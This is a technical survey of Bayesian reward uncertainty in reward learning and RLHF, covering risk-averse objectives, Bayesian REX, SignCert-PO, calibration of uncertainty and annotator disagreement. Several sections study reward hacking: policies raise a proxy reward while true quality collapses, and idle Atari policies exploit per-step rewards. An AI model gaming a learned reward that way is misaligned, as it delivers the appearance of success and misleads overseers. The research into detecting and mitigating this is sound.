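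One objection to using the mean reward, relayed in *Sequential Anomaly Detection using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020), is that its best policy may be inconsistent with the demonstrator's behaviour. This can only happen if the posterior gives some probability to rewards that don't fit the demonstrations, because the rewards that make a given policy optimal form a convex set, so an average of them makes it optimal too. If the demonstrator sometimes errs, departing from the demonstrations may be right. The objection is more serious when the aim is to predict what the demonstrator will do next.

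### What the argument assumes

The argument assumes that the utility is linear, that the system is risk-neutral and that it will ask no further questions. Linearity is the least important of these assumptions. If the utility is nonlinear in w, as with a neural network, the average parameters may be meaningless, but one can average the outputs of many sampled networks instead. That average is still a single utility function, which is enough for a risk-neutral system to choose a behaviour.

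Risk aversion can change which policy is chosen. Suppose one policy has a return of 10 under 95 of 100 sampled weight vectors and −50 under the other five, while a second has a return of 6 under all of them. The risky policy has the higher mean, 7, but its conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over the worst 5% of cases, is −50. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, choose the policy that maximises a weighted average of the mean and the CVaR. In this example, a 2% weight on the CVaR is enough for the safe policy to be chosen.

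BROIL combines the two approaches that Wirth and colleagues compared in 2016. It samples w from a posterior and then solves a linear program for the behaviour. The program's variables are how often the policy takes each action in each state, and the return under any sampled w is linear in these frequencies. The CVaR is piecewise linear, so adding a few variables makes the whole problem a linear program. BROIL needs a model of the environment and a list of all its states.

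Planning only for the worst case can make an agent excessively cautious, though it would be simpler. Brown, Niekum and Petrik give the example of a self-driving car that never merges onto a busy highway. They also note that the right amount of caution depends on the task. A car should treat an unknown object in the road as a hazard, but a robot vacuum cleaner risks much less harm when it meets an unfamiliar floor pattern.

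The spread also matters to a risk-neutral system that can still ask the person questions. Suppose the expected advantage of behaviour A over B is 0.2. If this difference is certain, asking is pointless. If it has a standard deviation of 1, B is better 42% of the time, and a reliable answer raises the expected utility of the final choice by 0.31. The system should then ask whenever asking reduces utility by less than 0.31. The mean is the same in both cases, so a point estimate isn't enough to decide whether to act or ask first.

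The mean depends on the scale of w, which noise-free comparisons don't determine. In the running example, the weight vectors (0.4, 1) and (−0.1, 1) both fit the two answers. If each has probability one half, their mean is (0.15, 1), so the system seeks more of feature 1. Multiplying the second vector by five doesn't change how it ranks behaviours, but the mean becomes (−0.05, 3), and the system avoids feature 1. Bayesian methods fix the scale by convention, for example by giving every w the same length or by using a prior under which length doesn't depend on direction. The theorem about the mean is correct once the scale is fixed, but the choice of scale can determine which behaviour is selected.

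### Over-optimisation

A system that optimises a learned reward tends to find behaviour that scores highly only because the reward estimate is wrong. In over-optimisation, also called reward hacking, the learned reward keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls.

Researchers can measure reward hacking by using a large "gold" reward model in place of people. The gold model labels the comparisons used to train a smaller proxy model, then judges the language model trained on the proxy's rewards. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports such a test with Dr.GRPO, a common training method. The proxy reward kept rising as the gold reward collapsed, and the proxy's accuracy on the language model's latest responses fell towards 50%, which is chance. On the AlpacaFarm benchmark, a 1.5-billion-parameter model beat the reference responses 38% of the time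 before this training and 27% afterwards.

Part of the problem comes simply from choosing the behaviour with the highest estimated utility. Suppose 1,000 candidate behaviours have true utilities with a standard deviation of 1, and the estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 2. The highest estimate will be about 7.2, but that behaviour's true utility will average only 1.4. This gap grows as the system searches more candidates.

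A correct posterior mean doesn't have this bias. In the example, it shrinks every estimate to a fifth of its size, so it predicts 1.4 for the winner and is right on average. If all the errors are equally large, the system still picks the same candidate. If some candidates have larger errors than others, the mean shrinks their estimates more, which can change the choice.

Over-optimisation is a good argument against using a point estimate that isn't shrunk towards a prior, such as a linear program's arbitrary weight on an untested feature. By itself, it doesn't justify being more cautious than optimising the posterior mean. That requires either risk aversion or doubt about the posterior itself, for example because the features miss something the person cares about. Such doubt is usually justified, but a wrong posterior can also have the wrong spread, so the spread is a useful warning only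 if it tends to be wide where the mean is wrong.

### Lower-bound objectives

The usual way to add caution is to maximise a lower bound instead of the mean:

score(τ) = μ · ψ(τ) − k × u(τ)

Here u(τ) is the standard deviation of the trajectory's utility and k sets the degree of caution. In the running example, the Laplace approximation gave a posterior centred on (0.26, 0.41), with standard deviations of 0.48 and 0.94. Suppose behaviour A offers two more units of feature 1 than the current behaviour, and B offers two more units of feature 2. Measured relative to the current behaviour, the scores are:

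| Behaviour | Mean | Standard deviation | Score with k = 0.5 | Score with k = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Current | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 0.52 | 0.97 | 0.03 | −0.45 |
| B | 0.82 | 1.88 | −0.12 | −1.06 |

The system chooses B if it uses the mean and A if it uses the lower bound with k = 0.5. With k = 1, it keeps its current behaviour.

These rankings also depend on the reference point. If the system already follows B and measures reward relative to B, switching to A has a mean of about −0.3 and a standard deviation of 2.3, so the system stays with B. If it already follows A and measures reward relative to A, it stays with A when k = 0.5. The reference has no uncertainty relative to itself, so ranking by a lower bound favours whichever behaviour the designer picks as the reference. Rankings by expected utility don't depend on the reference, because changing it adds the same constant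 to every mean.

*Inverse Reward Design* (2017) describes this problem for planning under the worst of several sampled weight vectors. If the designer shifts the features so that one of two actions has all-zero features, the worst-case planner picks that action unless the other has a positive reward under every sample. Of the several reference points compared in the study, the average features of the training environment gave the best results. The paper suggests that this was because the test environments resembled the training environment, and that the right reference point probably depends on the situation.

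In the main experiment of "Inverse Reward Design", a designer writes a reward for a robot that has to reach a target across dirt and grass, without considering that there might be lava. The method treats the written reward as evidence about what the designer wanted in the training environment. No lava appears there, so the weight on lava doesn't affect behaviour, and the posterior leaves it uncertain. In new environments, a robot that took the written reward literally often crossed lava, while one that planned for the worst case among weights sampled from the posterior largely avoided it. This also worked without a dedicated lava feature, when the robot saw only 50 raw measurements of each cell. It worked less well when the reward was based on a classifier that had never seen lava.

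The paper acknowledges that such a robot would avoid a pot of gold for the same reason it would avoid lava. It predicts that follow-up questions to the designer will be key because, unlike a penalty, they can distinguish gold from lava.

A demonstrator's behaviour can also be the reference. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021), which extends BROIL to policy-gradient training, explains that the system then imitates the demonstrator where the posterior is uncertain, but can improve on the demonstrator by visiting states more often if they are very likely good under the posterior and less often if they are very likely bad. This makes sense if the demonstrator is reasonably competent, because the reference is then a safe fallback as well as mathematically convenient.

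### Bayesian REX

Bayesian REX, the Atari system that samples only the weights on a frozen network's features, is a harder test of lower bounds. It learned each game from ranked demonstrations, with the score hidden. Brown and colleagues trained the network to rank the demonstrations, but so few rankings might not produce features that capture what matters in the game, so they added four other tasks. These were to predict the next features from an action, predict the action from two successive sets of features, estimate the time between two frames, and reconstruct the screen.

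The sampler fixed the length of the weight vector w at 1. The stored feature totals that speed up sampling also make it possible to evaluate a policy with little compute. Averaging the policy's feature totals over 100 runs and multiplying the averages by every sampled w gives a distribution over the policy's total reward. The 5th percentile of this distribution serves as a lower bound.

However, Brown and colleagues trained with a single reward function, either the posterior mean or the most probable sample (MAP). The table compares the resulting game scores with those of T-REX, an earlier method that learns a point estimate from the same demonstrations.

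| Game | Best demonstration | Posterior mean | MAP | T-REX |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 5,505 | 5,870 | 3,336 |
| Breakout | 32 | 391 | 393 | 221 |
| Enduro | 84 | 488 | 135 | 587 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 735 | 606 | 747 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,119 | 961 | 1,033 |

All three methods beat the best demonstration in every game. The posterior mean did better than T-REX in three games, but the two systems also learned their features differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of Bayesian inference. The mean and the MAP estimate, which share the same features and posterior, scored about the same in Beam Rider and Breakout, but in Enduro the mean scored more than three times as high. This gives some support for averaging over the posterior but doesn't support using its spread.

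The spread was useful for checking finished policies. A policy that does nothing and stays alive can exploit a learned reward that gives a little for every time step. Brown and colleagues compared such a policy with partly trained ones, the best of which is labelled D in the next table.

| Game | Policy | Predicted mean | Lower bound | True score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beam Rider | D | 57.6 | 31.5 | 2,587 |
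| Beam Rider | do nothing | 102.5 | −1,557 | 0 |
| Breakout | D | 13.9 | 6.2 | 41 |
| Breakout | trained on the MAP reward | 98.2 | −370 | 401 |
| Breakout | do nothing | 41.2 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Seaquest | D | 55.8 | 25.3 | 888 |
| Seaquest | do nothing | 2,472 | 843 | 0 |

In Beam Rider, the idle policy wrongly scored above policy D on the mean, but below it on the lower bound. The idle policy lasted almost 100,000 steps, so a small uncertainty about the reward per step became a very large uncertainty about the total. In Seaquest, the posterior was concentrated on wrong rewards, and the idle policy had by far the highest lower bound. In Breakout, the lower bound was low enough to rule out idling, but it was lowest for the best policy. That policy hit bricks that no demonstration had reached, so the ranked demonstrations gave no evidence of whether hitting them was good.

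A few more rankings corrected both failures. In Seaquest, adding one ranked example of the idle policy lowered that policy's bound to −578. In Breakout, ranking one run of the idle policy and one of the MAP policy raised the MAP policy's bound to 289 and lowered the idle policy's to −13.5. The Breakout result suggests that a system should respond to a low bound by asking for more rankings, because a system that only avoided low bounds would have rejected its best policy.

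A further test in Beam Rider shows that the lower bound can also be misleading when a policy has been optimised against the learned reward. Over the first 2,000 steps, a policy trained on the Bayesian REX reward had a lower bound of 38.1 and a true score of 649, while a policy trained on the real score had a lower bound of 19.5 and a true score of 2,135. The bound is therefore more reliable for checking policies that weren't optimised against the same posterior. None of these experiments trained a policy on the lower bound itself; Brown and colleagues left that to future work.

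### When averaging makes uncertain rewards look better

Language-model training usually maximises the reward minus β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the model has moved from its starting point. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) shows that one standard derivation based on a Bayesian treatment of the reward makes this objective less cautious.

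The derivation treats training as inference. It introduces an imaginary event, "this response is optimal", with probability exp(r/β) for a response with reward r. If r is uncertain, one averages this probability over the distribution of r and converts the result back into a reward:

effective reward = β log E[exp(r/β)]

The exponential function curves upwards, which gives high rewards more weight than equally likely low ones, so the effective reward is at least as high as the mean reward. If the reward is Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ², the effective reward is exactly μ + σ²/(2β).

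To get caution, Hahami and colleagues use a different argument. An adversary replaces the distribution of r with a worse one but pays β times the KL divergence between the two. The worst result the adversary can achieve is

effective reward = −β log E[exp(−r/β)]

which for a Gaussian is μ − σ²/2β.

Suppose β = 0.5, response A has a mean reward of 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and response B has a mean of 0.9 with a standard deviation of 0.5. The averaging derivation gives A an effective reward of 1.01 and B 1.15, so B ranks higher despite being less certain. The adversarial derivation gives A 0.99 and B 0.65, so A ranks higher. Both derivations use the same reward distributions, so knowing the uncertainty doesn't by itself determine whether to seek or avoid it.

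The increase comes from using exp(r/β) as a probability and doesn't follow from Bayes' theorem alone. For a Gaussian reward, this use is only an analogy, because exp(r/β) exceeds 1 whenever r is positive. The usual training objective is linear in the reward, so its expected value depends on the uncertain reward only through the mean μ, as in Ramachandran and Amir's theorem. Choosing cautious behaviour therefore requires an additional decision about risk or robustness.

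The adversarial formula connects several rules that developers already use with ensembles of reward models. It becomes the ensemble's mean when β is very large and the lowest reward that any member gives when β is very small. For a Gaussian, it matches uncertainty-weighted optimisation, which subtracts a multiple of the variance. Hahami and colleagues suggest 1/2β as a principled default for that multiple. The default is mainly a convenience, though, because they also note that the β for policy changes and the β for the adversary have different roles and needn't be equal.

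The Gaussian formula can also be too pessimistic. Suppose eight of ten reward models give a response a score of 1 and two give it 0. With β = 0.05, the exact formula gives 0.08, but the Gaussian formula gives about −1, far below any model's score. The Gaussian formula is still the paper's recommended default for small ensembles, because they contain too little information about the shape of the distribution. Small ensembles also give poor estimates of the variance, with a relative error of about 71% for five members. The paper is theoretical and has no experiments showing which problem matters more in practice.

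### A worst-case set around a point estimate

A system can also be cautious without any posterior. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* proposes a method called SignCert-PO, which starts from a single reward model and asks how much its last layer would have to change to reverse a training update. The direction of the update depends on the sign of the response's advantage A, and the baseline here is the average reward of a group of responses to the same prompt. If h is the response's feature vector and h̄ is the group's average, the smallest change in w that reverses the sign has length

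Δ = |A| / ‖h − h̄‖

SignCert-PO multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/Δ, where ε is the size of the changes to guard against. For a positive advantage, this gives A − ε‖h − h̄‖, a lower bound like the earlier one but with the length of the feature difference in place of the standard deviation. A posterior with the same spread in every direction would give the same form. For a negative advantage, the correction is upwards, so the method doesn't always penalise uncertain responses. It mainly shrinks updates based on uncertain advantages.

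With ε = 0.1, an advantage of 0.3 falls to 0.1 if the feature difference has length 2. If the length is 4, the advantage falls to −0.1, and training makes the response less likely. Such reversals are common because the method chooses ε so that the advantage changes sign for a fixed share of the responses in each batch. In one test that share was 40%, so the method does much more than ignore doubtful updates.

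The win rates below are against human-written or benchmark reference responses, as judged by a gold model. AdvPO, an earlier method, defines its worst-case set with a matrix built from the reward model's training data, so the set reflects which directions the comparisons tested.

| Task and model | Before training | Dr.GRPO | AdvPO | SignCert-PO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 16% | 21% | 47% | 60% |
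| Summaries, Qwen 1.5B | 27% | 67% | 58% | 66% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25% | 64% | 69% | 72% |
| Summaries, Qwen 3B | 36% | 90% | 90% | 91% |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen 1.5B | 38% | 27% | 36% | 49% |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen 3B | 48% | 42% | 49% | 51% |

SignCert-PO had the highest win rate of the methods tested in five of the six settings. In the sixth, Qwen 1.5B on summaries, it did no better than Dr.GRPO, and a method that changes the reward model's training reached a 78% win rate. SignCert-PO took about as long per training step as Dr.GRPO, while AdvPO took around 50% longer. An ensemble with a variance penalty did badly in several settings, but it used only three reward models, each smaller than the one the other methods used.

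These results weaken the case for computing a posterior, because the method with no information about which directions had been tested did at least as well as the one that had it. They don't settle the question, because AdvPO also applies caution differently, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the worst-case set's shape. A version of SignCert-PO that replaced ‖h − h̄‖ with the posterior standard deviation would be a more direct test. The study also chose every method's settings by gold win rate, which a developer with only the proxy model can't do.

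With a very small KL penalty, the gold reward collapsed under SignCert-PO too. The method's gains were largest with about 116,000 comparisons and shrank as the proxy model got more data, as one would expect if the method mainly compensates for a poorly determined reward.

### Variance-aware alignment

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings and found that they gave widely varying scores to the same response, a plain answer to the question of who created Superman. A developer who trains only one model would not see this variation. Their method penalises changes to a response's probability more heavily when its reward is uncertain, by multiplying the usual KL penalty for that response by the variance of its reward.

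A choice among three options, where the worst option also has the most uncertain estimate, illustrates the idea. Starting from equal probabilities, a policy that ignored the variance ended up worse than its starting point in 39% of 1,000 simulations, compared with 0.15% when the variance was included. A simplified version of the method is provably never more likely than the ordinary one to do worse than the starting policy, assuming that the errors for different responses are independent and average out to zero. However, reward models that share features tend to make the same mistakes on similar responses, so their errors are unlikely to be independent.

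Banerjee and colleagues trained 80 policies with each method for seven combinations of language model and reward source. In one combination, an ensemble of ten reward models supplied the rewards for GPT-2. In the others, a prompted language model gave a range of plausible scores for each text. The average true reward was statistically the same for both methods in all seven cases, but its variance across policies was 2.5 to 9 times lower with the variance-aware method. For GPT-2, that method reduced the share of policies that did worse than the original model from 29% to 5%.

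The paper reports a significant reduction in this share for every combination, but three of the reductions were small, one from 48% to 41% and two from 29% to 24%. With 80 policies per method, differences of that size could easily be due to chance. Since the share was 48% under ordinary training in the first case, that training barely improved on the original model, and there was little improvement for either method to preserve.

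Part of the lower variance may come from a stronger penalty. The prompted models scored texts from 1 to 100, and a score range wider than about 3.5 points has a variance above 1. For such ranges, the method strengthens the KL penalty and keeps the policy closer to the original model, even if every response is equally uncertain. A control with a uniformly stronger penalty would show how much of the reduction in variance depends on knowing which rewards are uncertain. When Banerjee and colleagues narrowed the scoring range from 1–100 to 1–10, the uncertainties became more alike, and the reduction in variance fell from 4.5-fold to 1.8-fold. This is some indirect evidence that knowing which rewards are uncertain helps, but narrowing the range also weakened the penalty, which could explain the smaller reduction.

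## Whether the estimated uncertainty can be trusted

Choosing informative questions and training cautiously both depend on the spread of the posterior. That spread is accurate only if the prior, the model of human error and the features are right, and the sampler or Gaussian approximation is close to the exact posterior. People who prefer point estimates can therefore object that a badly calibrated posterior is worse than none, because the system acts on a false measure of its uncertainty.

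### What a posterior leaves out

A system may fail to predict a person's next answer because it has too few comparisons to determine w. It may have an accurate estimate of w and still fail because the person answers close calls almost at random. Or the model may be wrong, for example because it lacks a feature that the person cares about. Researchers call the uncertainty from noisy answers aleatoric, and the uncertainty that more data or a better model could remove epistemic.

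A posterior over the weight vector w accounts for limited data through its spread and for noisy answers through its likelihood. It doesn't account for the possibility that the model is wrong, because Bayes' theorem only divides probability among the weight vectors the model allows.

Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position: Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete*, argue that this gap affects all the popular methods, including ensembles and Bayesian neural networks. These methods measure how much a model's predictions vary, but not how far the average prediction is from the truth. If a model makes a systematic error, its estimate of the noise grows to account for it, so the estimate of aleatoric uncertainty is too high and the estimate of epistemic uncertainty is too low.

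In one experiment, ten networks were trained on a curve with a complicated, almost noise-free part. The networks missed the true curve there but agreed with each other, so the ensemble's uncertainty estimate counted their errors as noise and showed little epistemic uncertainty. The ensemble also underestimated how much predictions vary with the training data, since its members had all learned from the same data. Training on 20 separate data sets, with ten random starting points each, gave a wider range of predictions. This was a regression problem, but many ensembles of reward models also train every member on the same comparisons.

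A reply, *Can we trust our models?* (2026), agrees that the spread of an epistemically calibrated model cannot encode bias, but argues that one can still trust such a model locally. The difficulty is establishing that a model is calibrated where it will be used.

### A missing feature

Suppose a robot carries coffee, and the person's true utility is the robot's speed minus twice the amount of coffee it spills. The only feature in the robot's reward model is speed. In every recorded run, one more unit of speed also spills one more unit of coffee, so each extra unit of speed lowers the true utility by 1.

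After 1,000 comparisons between runs that differ by one unit of speed, with Bradley-Terry noise, the posterior for the weight on speed has a mean of about −1 and a standard deviation of 0.07. The true weight, +1, is 28 standard deviations away. With 100,000 comparisons, the mean stays at −1 and the standard deviation falls to 0.007. When the cup has a lid, the person wants the robot to hurry, but under this posterior it is almost certain that the robot should go slowly.

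Testing the model on more comparisons of the same kind would not reveal the error, because the model correctly predicts that the person will choose the slower run 73% of the time.

Suppose instead that spilling is unrelated to speed, and the faster run is equally likely to spill one unit more or one unit less than the slower one. The person then prefers the faster run 61% of the time, and the posterior settles at 0.45 ± 0.06 instead of 1. The sign is right, but the model attributes the effect of the missing feature to human error, much as the networks did with the curve.

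Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, describe a similar case. A person pushes a robot arm away, but the robot's features don't include distance to the person, so it changes its objective in a way the person didn't intend. Tracking uncertainty doesn't help, because the robot assigns probabilities only to its existing hypotheses and none to the possibility that they are all wrong.

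One remedy is to estimate the person's reliability β together with the weights, as *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) does. A low β suggests the features explain the person's behaviour poorly. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020), the robot responds to a low β by learning a new feature instead of updating the weights.

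This check could catch the coffee robot's mistake in comparisons when spilling is unrelated to speed, although a careless person would produce the same low β. It would fail when speed and spilling always occur together, because speed then explains the answers as well as the true utility does.

### Wrong assumptions about the teacher

A wrong model of human error can also distort the posterior. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) proves that, when rewards are inferred from demonstrations, an arbitrarily small error in the assumed model of the person can cause a large error in the inferred reward. This is a worst case, and in the paper's experiments the reward error shrank consistently as the assumed behaviour came closer to the real behaviour. A wrong model can affect point estimates too, because minimising the Bradley-Terry loss makes the same assumptions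 about human error as computing the Bradley-Terry posterior.

*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) tested what happens when a robot chooses its questions using a posterior from flawed teaching. In the simulations, a robot arm carries a utensil or a cup of coffee past a person and various objects. A simulated teacher gives ten demonstrations that neglect one or two of the four features that matter, such as the distance to the person. The standard method assumes that the teacher paid equal attention to all four, so it wrongly infers that the teacher doesn't care about the neglected ones. The robot then has to use its first questions to correct this.

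Their alternative fits a Gaussian to the posterior and edits it. It keeps what the robot learned about the well-taught features, flattens the distribution for the neglected ones, and pulls the weights of irrelevant objects towards zero. Merker and colleagues scored each method by the true reward of the 20 test trajectories that its posterior mean ranked highest. The edited posterior beat the standard one by 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten, averaged over 20 combinations of scene and neglected features.

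Deleting part of the posterior therefore improved the result. The Gaussian approximation without the edits did worse than the sampled posterior, so it doesn't explain the improvement. In this task, correcting the prior helped more than computing the posterior accurately.

Editing the prior only helps if the system correctly identifies which features the teacher neglected. Merker and colleagues detect these from the variance in the demonstrations. When the system wrongly classed a well-taught feature as neglected, it discarded correct information and started at a disadvantage. The edited prior also gave significantly better results in a study with 12 people, but the researchers specified the neglected feature themselves.

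### The RewardUQ comparison

The broadest test of uncertainty estimates for language-model rewards is *RewardUQ*, which compares four methods:

- an ensemble of 20 small networks, or heads, on top of one frozen language model
- an ensemble of eight adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that modify the language model's layers
- dropout in the last hidden layer, with 20 random patterns
- a Bayesian linear head, which is the last-layer Gaussian with the unweighted H

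The dropout method fine-tunes a language model on the preferences, without a separate reward model, and scores a response by how much more probable the fine-tuning made it.

The study started from either Qwen 3, general language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, or Skywork models. The Skywork models are versions of Qwen 3 with up to 8 billion parameters, already trained as reward models on about 26 million preference pairs. Adapters and dropout take more computation, so the study used them only on models with up to 4 billion parameters. The training sets were UltraFeedback (about 62,000 comparisons), Skywork (77,000) and Tulu 3 (273,000). The final test was RewardBench, a widely used benchmark for reward models.

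Each method gives a response a reward and an interval around that reward. The study measured the expected calibration error of the predicted probabilities. For the intervals, it added the expected bound calibration error, which is the average amount by which the observed frequency of a preference exceeds the upper bound on its probability. An interval from 0 to 1 would always have a bound error of zero, so a low bound error doesn't show that the intervals are informative.

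The ranking score addresses this by counting confident predictions, meaning pairs whose two reward intervals don't overlap. If T predictions are right and F are wrong, and C_T and C_F of these are confident, the score is

C_T / (T + 0.2F) − C_F / (F + 0.2T)

Intervals that remove four fifths of a model's confident mistakes can still score worse than a point estimate if they also remove half of its confident correct predictions. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 pairs right. Without intervals, all its predictions count as confident, and it scores 80/84 − 20/36 = 0.40. If intervals leave it confident about 40 of the right predictions and 4 of the wrong ones, it scores 40/84 − 4/36 = 0.37. All four methods in the ranking estimate uncertainty, so the ranking shows which kind of uncertainty estimate did best but not whether any of them was better than a point estimate.

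The Bayesian linear head had the highest score in most settings, but it trailed the ensemble of heads on UltraFeedback. The starting model mattered more than the choice of method. The linear head and the ensemble of heads, which both keep the language model frozen, did much better when they started from Skywork than from Qwen 3. With Qwen 3, they fell behind adapters and dropout, which can adjust the features. Better features reduce a kind of error that a posterior over the last layer can't measure.

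The ranking score improved less and less as models grew larger, because of overconfidence, according to the study. Calibration was reasonable overall, with expected calibration errors mostly below 0.10 and bound errors mostly below 0.04. The bound error rose sharply for the ensemble of heads on the largest Qwen 3 model.

These figures come from methods tuned on UltraFeedback to meet limits on both calibration errors. The Bayesian head's intervals were set to extend only half a standard deviation on each side. Such an interval covers 38% of a Gaussian, so the good results aren't evidence that the untuned posterior had the right width.

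*RewardUQ* also warns about a mistake that can make uncertainty look much too large. Comparisons don't determine the overall level of the rewards, so each member of an ensemble can have a different level. If two members give the same reward differences between responses, but one scores every response 5 points higher, they predict the same preferences. Yet the standard deviation of their rewards for each response is 3.5. The study prevents this with a penalty that keeps rewards centred near zero. Measuring the spread of reward differences would also avoid the problem.

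The study evaluated the uncertainty estimates separately from the rest of the training process, so it trained no policies and can't show whether better intervals lead to better behaviour. In the PreferenceEKF experiments, better intervals made little difference to behaviour.

### Annotators who disagree

So far, w has described one person, but developers of language models usually pool answers from many people. Suppose half of these people want longer responses, with a weight of +2 on length, and half want shorter ones, with a weight of −2. If two responses differ only in length, people choose the longer one 50% of the time, just as they would if nobody cared about length.

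The posterior for a single w narrows around zero, with a standard deviation of 0.06 after 1,000 comparisons of responses that differ by one unit of length. Neither a single-peaked Gaussian nor the exact Bradley-Terry posterior can represent the two groups. A point estimate of zero hides the conflict between them, and the narrow posterior also makes the question look settled when it isn't.

Even a model with two groups would need several answers from the same person to find them. Two answers about length from one person would favour the same direction 79% of the time if the groups exist and 50% if nobody cares about length.

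Such conflicts are common. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines two data sets in which several annotators judged each pair of responses. Annotators preferred different responses in 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2, not counting pairs with only ties and slight preferences. The researchers examined samples by hand and found that factors such as length, complexity and unclear requests influenced over 75% of the disagreements.

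In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) examined how annotators' judgments are distributed when they disagree. In MultiPref, annotators were split over which response was better in 46% of pairs, and the judgments formed separate clusters in 37%. In HelpSteer2, where annotators also rate single responses, 24% of responses received both low and high ratings for helpfulness.

These percentages alone don't prove that there are groups with opposite tastes, because four annotators choosing at random would split on seven out of eight pairs on average. The reasons for disagreement that Zhang and colleagues identified are better evidence that much of the conflict is real. How often annotators disagree also depends on what they are judging. In MultiPref, they agreed completely about harmlessness in 87% of cases.

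Zhang and colleagues measured how well each reward model separates pairs on which annotators disagreed from pairs on which they agreed, using a detection score where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For models that give a single value, a small difference in reward within a pair counted as a sign of disagreement.

| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref detection | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 detection |
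| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bradley-Terry, trained on all answers | 65% | 0.44 | 68% | 0.49 |
| Gaussian, earlier training method | 53% | 0.55 | 57% | 0.57 |
| Gaussian, new training method | 66% | 0.62 | 68% | 0.58 |
| Distribution over ratings | not tested | not tested | 66% | 0.65 |

The Bradley-Terry models did slightly worse than chance, so they tended to give pairs that people disagreed about differences in reward at least as large as pairs they agreed about. The Gaussian models predict a mean and a variance for each response. The variance describes how much people's opinions differ, so unlike uncertainty about w, it shouldn't vanish as the data grow. The new training method also uses ties and the strength of each preference.

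Comparisons also cannot determine the scale of such a variance. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) prove in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that multiplying all the means and standard deviations by the same number leaves every predicted preference unchanged. The scale can still change which response a system chooses. Suppose a cautious system scores responses by the mean minus the variance. Response A has a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and response B has a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.1. B scores higher, at 0.79 to A's 0.75. Halving all four numbers leaves the predicted preference for A at 65%, but A now scores higher, at 0.44 to B's 0.40.

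Fang and colleagues fix the scale with two extra labels per response, one recording whether it exceeds a low standard of quality and the other whether it exceeds a high one. In their experiments, other reward models or language models supplied these labels, so errors in those models can cause errors in the estimated variance.

Wang and colleagues replace the Gaussian with a reward model that turns random noise step by step into a possible reward. Repeating this 32 times gives a sample of rewards whose distribution can have several peaks. For helpfulness, the average distance between the model's distribution and the human ratings was 0.80 points, compared with 1.03 for both a Gaussian and a point estimate. But the comparison used the same Gaussian for every response, so it doesn't show that several peaks are better than a Gaussian that adapts to each response. The model also produced several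 peaks for 38% of the responses on which people nearly agreed, compared with 63% of those with both low and high ratings.

The practical benefits were mixed. A language model trained with these rewards scored 74.8 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, compared with 73.6 for one trained with the better of two point-estimate reward models. Subtracting 0.4 standard deviations from the mean reward improved the choice among candidate responses by less than 0.4 percentage points. Skipping the 30% most uncertain decisions helped more, raising accuracy on one benchmark by 4.6 to 7.3 points, although a point-estimate model might achieve some of this gain by skipping pairs with close scores.

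Another option is to represent the population directly. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) proposes an ensemble of reward functions in which the share that prefers a response matches the share of people who do. It proves that the number of functions needed for a calibration error of ε grows only in proportion to 1/ε. Such an ensemble would still represent both groups in the length example, however many answers the developer collected.

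### Whether a bad posterior is worse than none

Several of these results support the objection. In the tests by Shin and colleagues, questions chosen with dropout usually led to worse behaviour than random ones. In the robot simulations, a posterior based on flawed teaching did worse than one with the misleading parts removed. The earlier way of training a Gaussian reward model was 10 to 12 percentage points less accurate than Bradley-Terry on the same data sets.

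In each case, though, a better uncertainty estimate removed the harm. Choosing questions by ensemble disagreement usually worked better than choosing them at random, the edited prior sped up learning, and the new training method restored the Gaussian model's accuracy to the level of Bradley-Terry. These results are a good reason to test a posterior before relying on it, but they give little reason to avoid computing one.

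A wrong model also misleads a point estimate. The coffee robot would learn a weight of −1 on speed with either method. The posterior does extra harm if the robot uses it to choose questions, because the robot will treat the effect of speed as settled and stop asking about it. A robot that asks random questions might eventually ask about a run with a lid on the cup and find that the person's preference has reversed.

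Jiménez and colleagues recommend treating an estimate of epistemic uncertainty as a lower bound, estimating it with several methods, and checking separately for bias with held-out data or expert knowledge. A high estimate is then a good reason to ask more questions, but a low one isn't enough reason to stop. The held-out data have to include the situations where the system will be used, which for the coffee robot means cups with lids.
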